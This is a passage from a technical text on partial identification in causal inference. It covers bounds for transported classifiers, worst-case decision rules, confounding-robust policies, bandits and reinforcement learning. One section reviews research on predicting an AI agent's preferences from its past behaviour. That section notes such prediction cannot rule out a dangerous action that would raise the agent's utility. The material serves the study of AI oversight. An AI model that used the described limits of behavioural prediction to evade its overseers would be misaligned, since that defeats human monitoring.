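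With response types, the upper bound is a linear program. The target's unknowns are the shares of eight types, which combine two values of X with four ways Y can respond to X. The program maximises the share of the target for which Y equals X, subject to these constraints:

- The model of each source reproduces that source's table.
- The shares of the four ways Y can respond are the same in the target as in the first source.
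- The share with X=1 is the same in the target as in the second source, where it is 14%.

The maximum is 95.75%, which this model attains:

| How Y responds | Share | X in source 1 | X in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 72.25% | 1 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 18.25% | 0 | 1 for 14% of the population, 0 for the rest |
| Equals X | 9.5% | 1 for half, 0 for half | 0 |

In the first source, the classifier is wrong only for the last group. In the target, it is wrong for 72.25% + 14% + 9.5% = 95.75% of the population. The second source helps only by fixing the share with X=1, because Y may respond differently there.

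Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst case of only 0.18 for this classifier and describe it as the best possible. They found this figure by numerical search, but the model in the table shows it is not a valid bound. No fixed rule does well in the worst case. Always predicting 1 can also be wrong 95.75% of the time, and the other two rules can be wrong every time. Guessing at random is wrong half the time.

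Their general version of the program matches the response types of one variable at a time, so its bounds are too loose when two unchanged variables share a hidden cause. If the second hospital were identical to the first, the drug rule's error rate would be exactly 30%. But matching the treatment rate and the patients' response types separately would allow 100%, because it ignores which types of patient get the drug. Matching the two jointly fixes this.

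### Searching for the worst environment

Because these programs grow quickly with the number of variables, Jalaldoust and colleagues also search with neural causal models. Their algorithm, *Neural-TR*, has five steps:

1. Drop the variables that have no effect on those in the query.
2. Split the rest into confounded groups, the sets of variables connected by two-headed arrows.
3. If a source shares all of a group's mechanisms with the target, learn the group's behaviour from that source and keep it fixed.
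4. Model each remaining group with neural networks in every environment, using the same parameters wherever a mechanism is shared.
5. Adjust the networks to maximise the query plus Λ times the log-likelihood of the source data.

The third step can remove most of the problem. The last step is a penalised search like those in the section on continuous treatments, and it can overshoot or fall short for the same reasons. In the three-classifier example, the search found worst cases of 90% for the first classifier and 5% for the third, but the true values are 100% and 10%. The theorem that Neural-TR gives the right bound in large samples assumes that the search finds the maximum.

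They also describe a Gibbs sampler that draws compatible models, and report that its upper bounds match those from the search. This match offers little reassurance in the two-source example, because the search missed the maximum there by a wide margin.

*Causal Robust Optimization*, or CRO, uses the search to train a classifier:

1. Start with a random classifier.
2. Use Neural-TR to find the compatible target in which it does worst, and generate data from that target.
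3. Retrain the classifier to minimise its highest error rate across all the targets found so far.
4. Repeat until the new worst case is at most δ above the highest error rate on the earlier targets.

With discrete variables and an exact search, the loop stops after finitely many rounds, and the classifier's worst-case error is within δ of the lowest possible. If the search misses the worst target, the loop can stop early with a false guarantee, as it did at 0.18.

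CRO was tested on images of handwritten digits, where the task is to tell whether the digit is five or more. Each image is red or green, and the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. In the target, colour may depend on the label in any way.

| Training method | Worst-case error found |
|---|---|
| Minimise the average error | 0.95 |
| Minimise the higher of the two source errors (group DRO) | 0.90 |
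| Look for features that predict equally well in both sources (IRM) | 0.65 |
| CRO | 0.25 |
| Remove the colour before training | 0.25 |

CRO's second classifier relied almost entirely on colour. The search then produced a target with the opposite colours, and a classifier trained on both versions had to use the shape of the digit. Only CRO was given the diagram, as Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison favours it. Removing the colour by hand uses the same knowledge and works just as well.

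Finding the worst target here does not require a search. The error rate is an average over the colours, so the worst target gives each label the colour on which the classifier makes more mistakes. A search is more useful when hidden causes link the variables that change, but it is also more likely to fail in that case.

*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) studies a similar pair of sources and a small amount of data from the target. It derives sharp bounds on the probability of each label given X in the target, and shows that every value between them is possible. If every mechanism in the target is new, the classifier's risk falls only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of target observations.

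### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, apply the same reasoning to an AI agent. The unknown model is now the agent's own model of the world, and the question is which decision the agent would prefer after something changes. They make four main assumptions:

- A structural causal model without loops can represent the agent's picture of the world.
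- The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility in that model.
- The model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. They call such an agent *grounded*.
- The observer sees the utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and has data on every decision.

In the example, an agent chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1, and the utility Y is 1 if the patient does well. There are five equally common types of patient. Models A and B below both fit the training data, but they make different predictions about what would happen if another drug fixed everyone's blood pressure at Z=1. Each pair gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then treatment 1.

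| Patient type | Z in training | Outcomes in training | Outcomes if Z=1, model A | Outcomes if Z=1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

An agent with model A would choose treatment 1, and an agent with model B would choose treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already Z=1 in training. The training data don't restrict what would happen to the other 60%.

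The *preference gap* is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another in the agent's model. With Z fixed at 1, the expected utility is between 0.4 and 1.0 for treatment 1 and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which model B attains. The smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both are negative, so we can't rule out either treatment.

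### When a decision can be ruled out

An agent is *weakly predictable* if we can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if we can rule out all but one. Suppose an intervention sets Z to z, and the agent sees context c before it decides. For each decision d, let a_d be the share of training cases with both Z=z and context c, let m_d be the average utility in those cases, and let r_d be the share of cases with any other value of Z. With no other knowledge of the diagram, Bellot and colleagues prove that we can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

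m_d·a_d / (a_d + r_d) > (m_d*·a_d* + r_d*) / (a_d* + r_d*)

The left side is the lowest expected utility of d, and the right side is the highest expected utility of d*. Both come from the no-assumption argument. The denominators are the largest shares of cases that could be in context c after the intervention. The left side minus the right side is a sharp lower bound on the preference gap, because a single model can combine the worst case for d with the best case for d*.

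If the agent sees no context and the utility is 0 or 1, the condition becomes

P_d(z, Y=1) + P_d*(z, Y=0) > 1

where P_d is the distribution of the training data under decision d.

Suppose a share p of training cases had Z=z under either decision. To rule out d*, the success rate of d among those cases must exceed that of d* by more than (1 − p)/p. If p is 0.8, a difference above 0.25 is enough. If p is 0.5 or less, no difference is large enough. In the medical example, p is 0.4, so we couldn't have ruled out treatment 0 even if treatment 1 had always worked at Z=1 and treatment 0 had never worked.

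It can help to ground the agent in additional environments where experimenters fixed some of the variables that the intervention will change. Bellot and colleagues take the highest lower limit for d and the lowest upper limit for d* across all the environments. They state that we can rule out d* if and only if the lower limit for d exceeds the upper limit for d*. Their proof of sharpness covers two environments, and with three the formula can be too conservative.

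Suppose blood pressure and heart rate are each high in half of patients, independently of each other. One training environment leaves both alone, one fixes blood pressure at high, and one fixes heart rate at high. Whenever both are high, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 never does. We want to predict each treatment's success rate when both are fixed at high. In any single environment, at most half of patients have both high, so the formula gives a success rate of at least 0.5 for treatment 1 and at most 0.5 for treatment 0, which does not rule out treatment 0. But the 75% of patients with at least one naturally high reading have both high in at least one of the environments. Combining the environments therefore tightens the bounds to 0.75 and 0.25, which rules out treatment 0.

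### When the change is unspecified

Sometimes we know which mechanism will change but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the preference gap can then be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the training data. For example, the new mechanism might give every patient the blood pressure level they would not have had in training, and the data do not restrict their outcomes at that level.

Knowing the distribution of the agent's inputs after the change helps a little. Suppose the agent moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have Z=1, compared with 40% in training. For patients with Z=1, Bellot and colleagues' formula gives lower limits of −0.55 on the gap in favour of treatment 1 and −1 on the gap in favour of treatment 0. They say the formula is valid but not generally sharp. The second limit is not sharp, because it allows treatment 1 an average utility of 1.11 when the maximum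 is 1. Capping the average at 1 raises the limit to −0.89, which a compatible model attains.

### Perceived fairness and harm

The same approach applies to what an agent's model implies about the fairness of a decision, measured by how the expected utility of people in one group, defined by sex for example, would change if they had belonged to the other group. If their average utility under the decision is m, the sharp interval for this change is [−m, 1 − m]. The interval always contains zero, so we can never conclude from behaviour that an agent regards its decision as unfair. We also can't conclude that the agent regards the decision as nearly fair, because the interval always has width 1.

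Bellot and colleagues also consider *direct discrimination*, the effect of changing the group while holding everything else in the context fixed. They say behaviour can bound this effect, unlike the first quantity. But its interval also always contains zero and has a width of at least 1, like the no-assumption interval for an ATE.

Harm is more tractable. A decision harms someone if they would have done better under a baseline decision. Let a be the success rate of the decision and b that of the baseline. The sharp bounds on the share harmed are

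max(0, b − a) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(b, 1 − a)

These are the bounds Tian and Pearl derived for trials. The printed theorem has *a* where its definition of harm requires 1 − *a*. For the earlier trial, in which 60% recovered with the drug and 55% without it, the printed version gives [0.15, 0.55] instead of the correct [0, 0.40].

### How much the assumptions matter

Grounding is a strong assumption, since few agents learn the exact effect of every decision on every variable. Bellot and colleagues therefore relax it, along with the assumption that the observer sees the agent's true utility. In the medical example, the lower limits on the two preference gaps become:

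| Assumption | In favour of treatment 1 | In favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded, utility observed | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Predicted probabilities off by up to 0.1 in total variation | −0.60 | −0.90 |
| Agent pursues a proxy that is 1 in at least 90% of cases where Y=1 | −0.64 | −0.82 |

For the second row, they report −0.55 and −0.88, the lowest values they found by sampling distributions at random. The exact minima are lower, so their limits are slightly too optimistic. The limits in the third row hold only if the observer knows how closely the proxy follows the observed utility. Without that knowledge, both limits fall to −1.

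The analysis also allows for an agent that notices only differences in utility above some threshold λ. We can then rule out a decision only if the gap exceeds λ. The limits become tighter, however, if we assume in the diagram that a measured variable accounts for all the confounding between blood pressure and the outcome.

Two features of the result limit its use for safety. First, the formulas depend on what happens after each decision, not on which decisions the agent tends to make. For a grounded agent, the bounds on its preferences are the same as our own bounds on which decision is actually better, because the real environment is also one of the compatible models. We can therefore rule out only decisions that actually have lower utility, so this method can't rule out a dangerous action that would raise utility. Second, Bellot and colleagues note that they don't model agents trained to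 follow rules regardless of expected utility, or systems with feedback.

Watching an agent adapt to many changes can reveal much more. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents with a known utility that keep performing well when the mechanisms around them change. If such an agent always chooses optimally, its choices determine the causal diagram and the joint distribution of everything that affects its utility. Related work recovers an approximate model of the environment from a capable agent's actions towards many goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends that work to agents that see only part of their environment.

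These results depend on the agent's competence in the real environment, which an observer may be unable to confirm. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that, without this competence, a model can account for an agent's observed performance and still be wrong about how the environment works. The paper concludes that observing a policy is not enough to identify the underlying model, and that someone must check the agent's competence separately.

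## Choosing an action when only bounds are known

More records of the same kind would not narrow the interval for the ATE, so a health service has to decide about the drug without knowing the exact value. The decision is still easy if the whole interval lies on one side of zero. If hidden factors can at most double or halve a patient's odds of taking the drug (Λ = 2), the ATE is between 0.133 and 0.558. Treating everyone then gives more recoveries than treating no one in every compatible model, so treatment *dominates*. If the health service considers the side effects as bad as losing 15 recoveries per 100 people treated, the ATE must exceed 0.15 instead of zero, which the bounds at Λ = 2 do not guarantee.

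An interval with zero as an endpoint can also be enough to choose an action. If the drug never harms anyone, the ATE is in [0, 0.70], so treatment is at least as good as the other action in every compatible model and strictly better in some. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls the other action weakly dominated and reports a consensus among decision theorists against choosing such actions.

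The better action can be known even when the intervals for the two recovery rates overlap, as they do in the earlier example with two hospitals. No single model in that example combines the endpoints that would favour the drug. The sharp interval for the ATE is [−0.224, −0.006], so withholding the drug is better in every compatible model.

### Maximin and minimax regret

With no assumptions, the ATE for the 1,000 patients is in [−0.30, 0.70], and neither action dominates. Suppose a lottery gives the drug to a share δ of patients. The recovery rate is then

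(1 − δ) × P(Y_0=1) + δ × P(Y_1=1)

The *maximin* rule is to choose the action with the best worst case. The worst case is 0.30 if everyone gets the drug and 0.20 if no one does. If a fraction δ gets the drug, the worst case is 0.20 + 0.10δ, which is highest at δ = 1, so a maximin planner treats everyone.

*Regret* is the difference between the best recovery rate available in a model and the rate the chosen action gives in that model. The *minimax regret* rule is to make the largest possible regret as small as possible. Let the ATE lie between L and U, with L below zero and U above it. If the drug works, treating everyone would have been best, and the regret is (1 − δ) times the ATE, which is at most (1 − δ)U. If the drug harms, treating no one would have been best, and the regret is at most δ × (−L). Raising δ lowers the first limit and raises the second, so their maximum is smallest where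 they are equal:

δ = U / (U − L), maximum regret = −UL / (U − L)

For the drug, δ is 0.70 and the maximum regret is 0.21.

| Share treated | Worst-case recovery rate | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The no-assumption interval always has width 1, so the share treated is U and the maximum regret is U(1 − U). *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) shows that a minimax-regret planner gives everyone the same treatment only if one treatment dominates.

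The formula requires the sharp interval for the ATE. In the two-hospital example, subtracting the separate intervals gives [−0.227, 0.023], so the planner would give 9% of patients a drug that lowers the recovery rate in every compatible model.

Assumptions change the recommendations as follows:

| Assumptions | ATE | Maximin, if the choice is everyone or no one | Share treated under minimax regret | Maximum regret |
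|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [−0.30, 0.70] | everyone | 70% | 0.21 |
| MTS | [−0.30, 0.42] | no one | 58% | 0.17 |
| Λ = 5 | [−0.16, 0.64] | everyone | 80% | 0.13 |
| Λ = 2 | [0.13, 0.56] | everyone | 100% | 0 |

Assuming that healthier people choose the drug (MTS) changes the maximin choice from the drug to no drug. The assumption raises the worst case without the drug from 0.20 to 0.33 and leaves the worst case with the drug at 0.30.

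### Objections to each rule

Maximin tends to favour the action most people already take. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 patients took the drug and 90 of them recovered, compared with 300 of the other 900. The worst-case recovery rate is 0.09 with the drug and 0.30 without it, so a maximin planner would withhold the drug even though 90% of the patients who took it recovered. The drug's worst case is low mainly because so few patients took it. The ATE is in [−0.31, 0.69], so a minimax-regret planner would treat 69% of patients.

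A different flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. Suppose two models fit the data. Treatment A has a recovery rate of 0.50 in the first and 0.40 in the second, and B has 0.30 and 0.65. The largest regret is 0.25 for A and 0.20 for B, so a planner who can't split patients between treatments chooses B. Now add treatment C, with rates of 0.90 and 0. The largest regrets become 0.40 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.65 for C, so the planner switches to A.

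The rule may also fail to single out one action when the planner has only a sample. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that many ways of turning the data into a decision can then have the same, smallest maximum regret. The best rule also depends on how the planner scores regret. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) averages the square of regret over samples and finds that the best rule then always splits, however narrow the identified set.

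Splitting raises an ethical problem because it gives different treatments to patients who look identical. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of "equal treatment of equals" often forbid this. For the drug, such a ban raises the smallest possible maximum regret from 0.21 to 0.30. A defender of splitting can reply that a lottery gives every patient the same chance of treatment. It also creates a randomised trial. With 700 patients treated and 300 not, the health service would estimate the ATE with a standard error of at most 0.035, and could treat later patients accordingly. But if the drug works, the 300 untreated patients get no benefit from the smaller average regret, and a doctor with a single patient cannot spread the risk across a group.

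A Bayesian planner puts a probability distribution on the compatible models and chooses the action with the highest expected recovery rate. The main argument for this is that a far-fetched model should not determine the decision. Maximin and minimax regret give the medically implausible model that gives L = −0.30 as much influence as any other.

Since the recovery rate is linear in δ, a Bayesian planner treats everyone if the expected ATE is positive and no one if it is negative. In the earlier formula,

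ATE = 0.10 + 0.20a + 0.40b − 0.30c − 0.10d

where a to d are shares that the data leave open. A planner who expects each to be 0.5 has an expected ATE of 0.20 and treats everyone. A sceptic who thinks the drug rarely changes anything might expect a = 0.90, b = 0.02, c = 0.95 and d = 0.10. The expected ATE is then −0.007, and the sceptic treats no one. Manski accepts the Bayesian rule for planners who find some distribution credible, and recommends the others for those who don't.

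Some planners prefer to keep the status quo until the evidence is conclusive. Medical researchers often do this by keeping the existing treatment unless a test rejects the hypothesis of no difference. Manski objects that this convention ignores how much patients lose from each kind of error. If the status quo is no drug, keeping it has a maximum regret of 0.70, the highest in the table.

### Policies that depend on the patient

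A *policy* assigns each patient a treatment, or a probability of treatment, based on measured covariates. In an earlier example, the ATE was in [−0.10, 0.90] for women and [−0.50, 0.50] for men. If we apply minimax regret within each group, we treat 90% of women and 50% of men. Measured against the best policy for each sex, the maximum regret is 0.09 for women and 0.25 for men, or 0.17 on average. Treating 70% of both groups would have a maximum regret of 0.31 by the same standard. So knowing patients' sex improves the decision even though it doesn't narrow the interval for the overall ATE.

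Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, start from a baseline policy π₀, such as current practice, and look for a policy π that improves on it even in the worst case. With V for the average outcome, and higher outcomes better, their objective is

maximise over π: the minimum of V(π) − V(π₀) over all permitted weights

Under Tan's limit on confounding, a patient whose treatment had estimated probability e can have any weight between 1 + (1/e − 1)/Λ and 1 + (1/e − 1)Λ. For each candidate policy, the program sorts patients by their contribution to the difference and searches for a cutoff to find the worst weights. It then adjusts the policy and repeats.

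The baseline's improvement over itself is zero, so if it is among the candidates, the largest worst-case improvement can't be negative. Kallus and Zhou prove that the chosen policy is therefore no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This guarantee requires that the true confounding stays within the limit.

The rule measures "regret" as the difference from the baseline, so it is not minimax regret in Manski's sense, and the choice of baseline can decide the outcome. At Λ = 5 the ATE of the drug is in [−0.16, 0.64], and a hospital following the rule would keep its current policy, whether that is to treat everyone or no one. This suits medicine if current practice rests on good evidence, but it can also preserve bad practice.

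Kallus and Zhou tested the method on data from the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone replacement therapy in an observational study and a randomised trial. The observational study had suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but the trial's therapy arm was stopped early because heart disease was dangerously common in it. They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure minus an invented bonus for receiving the therapy, so lower values were better.

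With a bonus of 0.93, methods that assumed no hidden confounding did worse than treating no one. The robust policies changed the average outcome by between −0.47 and 0.25, depending on the limit, so only some did better than treating no one. With small bonuses, the robust method mostly kept to the baseline. With bonuses above 1, it was too cautious, and methods that ignored confounding did better by treating more women.

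A real planner has no trial to help choose the limit. Kallus and Zhou suggest training a policy at each of several limits, then computing its worst case at all the others. Here, leaving out a typical covariate changed the odds of treatment by a factor of about 0.8 to 1.2. The policy trained at 1.14 was safe for confounding up to 1.2 and lost little if the confounding was weaker. The policy trained at 1.05 could do harm if the confounding was between 1.1 and 1.2.

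Because the method rescales the weights, its bounds are wider than necessary. In the drug example, it would stop recommending a switch away from treating no one once Λ reached about 2.45, instead of 2.67. *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) replaces these bounds with sharp ones. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) adds a more efficient estimator and extends it to improvement over a baseline. In its simulations, the new estimator outperformed Kallus and Zhou's as confounding grew.

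### Several treatments

Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules*, choose among any number of treatments using an interval for each. For a patient with given covariates, the worst-case loss of treatment a is

(highest upper bound among the other treatments) − (lower bound for a)

and the rule is to choose the treatment with the smallest loss. For the drug table, the loss is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 with the drug and 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 without it, which matches minimax regret when splitting is not allowed. The loss can be overstated if no single model combines the two endpoints.

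Estimated bounds are noisy, so the method learns a smooth rule instead of applying this formula to each patient separately. It represents k treatments as the corners of a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three treatments and a tetrahedron for four. A kernel method or neural network maps each patient's covariates to a point in the same space, and the patient gets the treatment whose corner is closest in direction. During training, each treatment has a weight that increases as the point's direction gets closer to that of its corner, and the method minimises the weighted average of the worst-case losses.

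The simulations had three treatments, an instrument with three values and 12,000 training patients. When there was no hidden confounding, methods that assumed there was none chose the best treatment for about 78–93% of patients. Under the strongest confounding, this fell to about 57% for a method based on decision trees and 70% for the others. The accuracy of the interval-based rules fell more slowly, and they did better at all but the weakest levels of confounding. But with an uninformative instrument, they did no better than an uninformed choice. They also did much worse with four treatments, because an instrument with three values can't constrain four outcome rates tightly.

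Hruza and colleagues computed the bounds in their simulations from the true probabilities. The simulations therefore show that the learned rules come close to the direct formula, but do not show that smoothing helps when the bounds are noisy, which is the main reason to learn a rule.

### Using bounds to speed up experiments

In a *bandit problem*, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among actions, often called arms, and sees the result each time. A standard method computes an upper confidence bound for each arm, which is the highest average reward that is plausible given the results so far, and tries the arm with the highest bound. Arms with few results have wide margins of uncertainty, so the method keeps trying them until they look clearly worse.

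Old, confounded records can shorten this exploration. Gong, You and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds*, use them to compute a causal interval [l, h] for each arm. They discard any arm whose h is below another arm's l, and cap the remaining arms' confidence bounds at h. If the causal intervals are valid, they prove these limits on how often the method tries an inferior arm in T rounds:

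| Upper causal bound h of the inferior arm | Expected number of tries |
|---|---|
| Below another arm's lower bound | 0 |
| Below the best arm's true average | at most the number of arms |
| At or above the best arm's true average | at most 8σ² log T / Δ² |

Here Δ is the gap between the arm's true average and the best one, and σ² is the largest variance its causal interval allows.

The intervals are [0.30, 0.90] with the drug and [0.20, 0.60] without it. They overlap, so neither arm can be discarded. Suppose the true rates are 0.75 with the drug and 0.33 without it. The cap of 0.60 on the no-drug arm is below 0.75, so the method withholds the drug from at most two patients on average, however long it runs. Without the cap, that limit would be about 106 for 10,000 patients. If the true rates were 0.55 and 0.50, the cap would not help, because it is above 0.55.

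*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates both situations with two arms. When the gap was 0.3, the inferior arm's cap of 0.3 was below the best arm's average, and the capped method settled on the best arm almost immediately. When the gap was 0.1, the cap was 0.5, too high to matter, and the capped method performed like the standard one. A third method, which treated the confounded records as experimental results, did worst in both cases.

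*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* similarly combines discarding and capping for actions that may set several variables at once. It also uses the causal diagram to derive an upper bound on the best reward any action could achieve, and caps every arm at that bound.

### When a wrong bound is worse than none

An invalid bound can stop the bandit from ever finding the best arm, whereas a valid bound that is too loose leaves it no worse off than having no bound. Suppose the true recovery rates are again 0.75 with the drug and 0.33 without it, but an analyst caps the drug's rate at 0.30 using records from a hospital with different patients. The no-drug arm's upper confidence bound will almost always stay above 0.33, so the method almost never tries the drug and the mistake goes undetected. Over 10,000 patients, this loses about 4,200 recoveries, compared with at most about 44 for the standard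 method without bounds.

The damage depends on which arm has the error and how large the error is. A cap of 0.50 on the drug would also be invalid, but it is above 0.33, so the method would still settle on the drug after some extra exploration. A cap that is too low on an inferior arm only speeds up learning. An error is serious when it puts the best arm's cap below a rival's true average, or a rival's lower bound above the best arm's upper bound.

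*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* gives an example in which the success rate in Houston is 0.6 with a blood-pressure drug and 0.4 without it. In Boston, where a hidden factor is more common, the rates are 0.3 with the drug and 0.7 without it. (The paper's printed formula for the outcome does not give these figures, but they are correct if the outcome depends only on blood pressure.) An algorithm that used narrow intervals centred on the Houston rates would discard the better option in Boston, no drug, before treating the first patient there.

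Gong and colleagues protect against estimation error by widening each interval by a margin ε before discarding anything. They also count an estimated cap as 1/ε² earlier observations, so a cap with a margin of 0.05 has the weight of 400 patients, and new results can eventually outweigh it. The guarantee holds only if ε covers the error, which is hard to establish when the records come from another population.

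### Decisions over many steps

*Reinforcement learning* covers problems in which each action also changes the situation for the next one, as when this week's dose affects next week's health. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies Tan's limit at every step, with the patient's current state in place of the covariates.

Uncertainty compounds over time because the probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities at each step. If a patient has an even chance of treatment each week and Λ is 1.5, the largest permitted weight for one week is 1.5 times the smallest. Over ten weeks, the ratio can reach 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If a policy keeps a patient well each week with a probability between 0.90 and 0.98, the probability of staying well for ten weeks is between 0.35 and 0.82, so the interval's width grows from 0.08 to 0.47.

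Errors grow in the same way. If the weekly probability could be as low as 0.88, the ten-week probability could be 0.28, so an error of 0.02 in the weekly bound becomes an error of 0.07. A search over policies makes this worse because it favours actions with the highest lower bounds, which are disproportionately the ones whose lower bounds are too high.

Multiplying weekly bounds can also give the wrong answer when every weekly figure is exact, because hidden factors may persist from week to week. Suppose half of patients are robust and always stay well, while the other half stay well each week with probability 0.80. The average probability in the first week is 0.90, so treating the weeks as independent gives a 0.35 probability of staying well for all ten. The true probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80¹⁰ = 0.55, because robust patients make up a growing share of those still well. If hidden factors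 persist, the bounds have to come from a model of the whole sequence.
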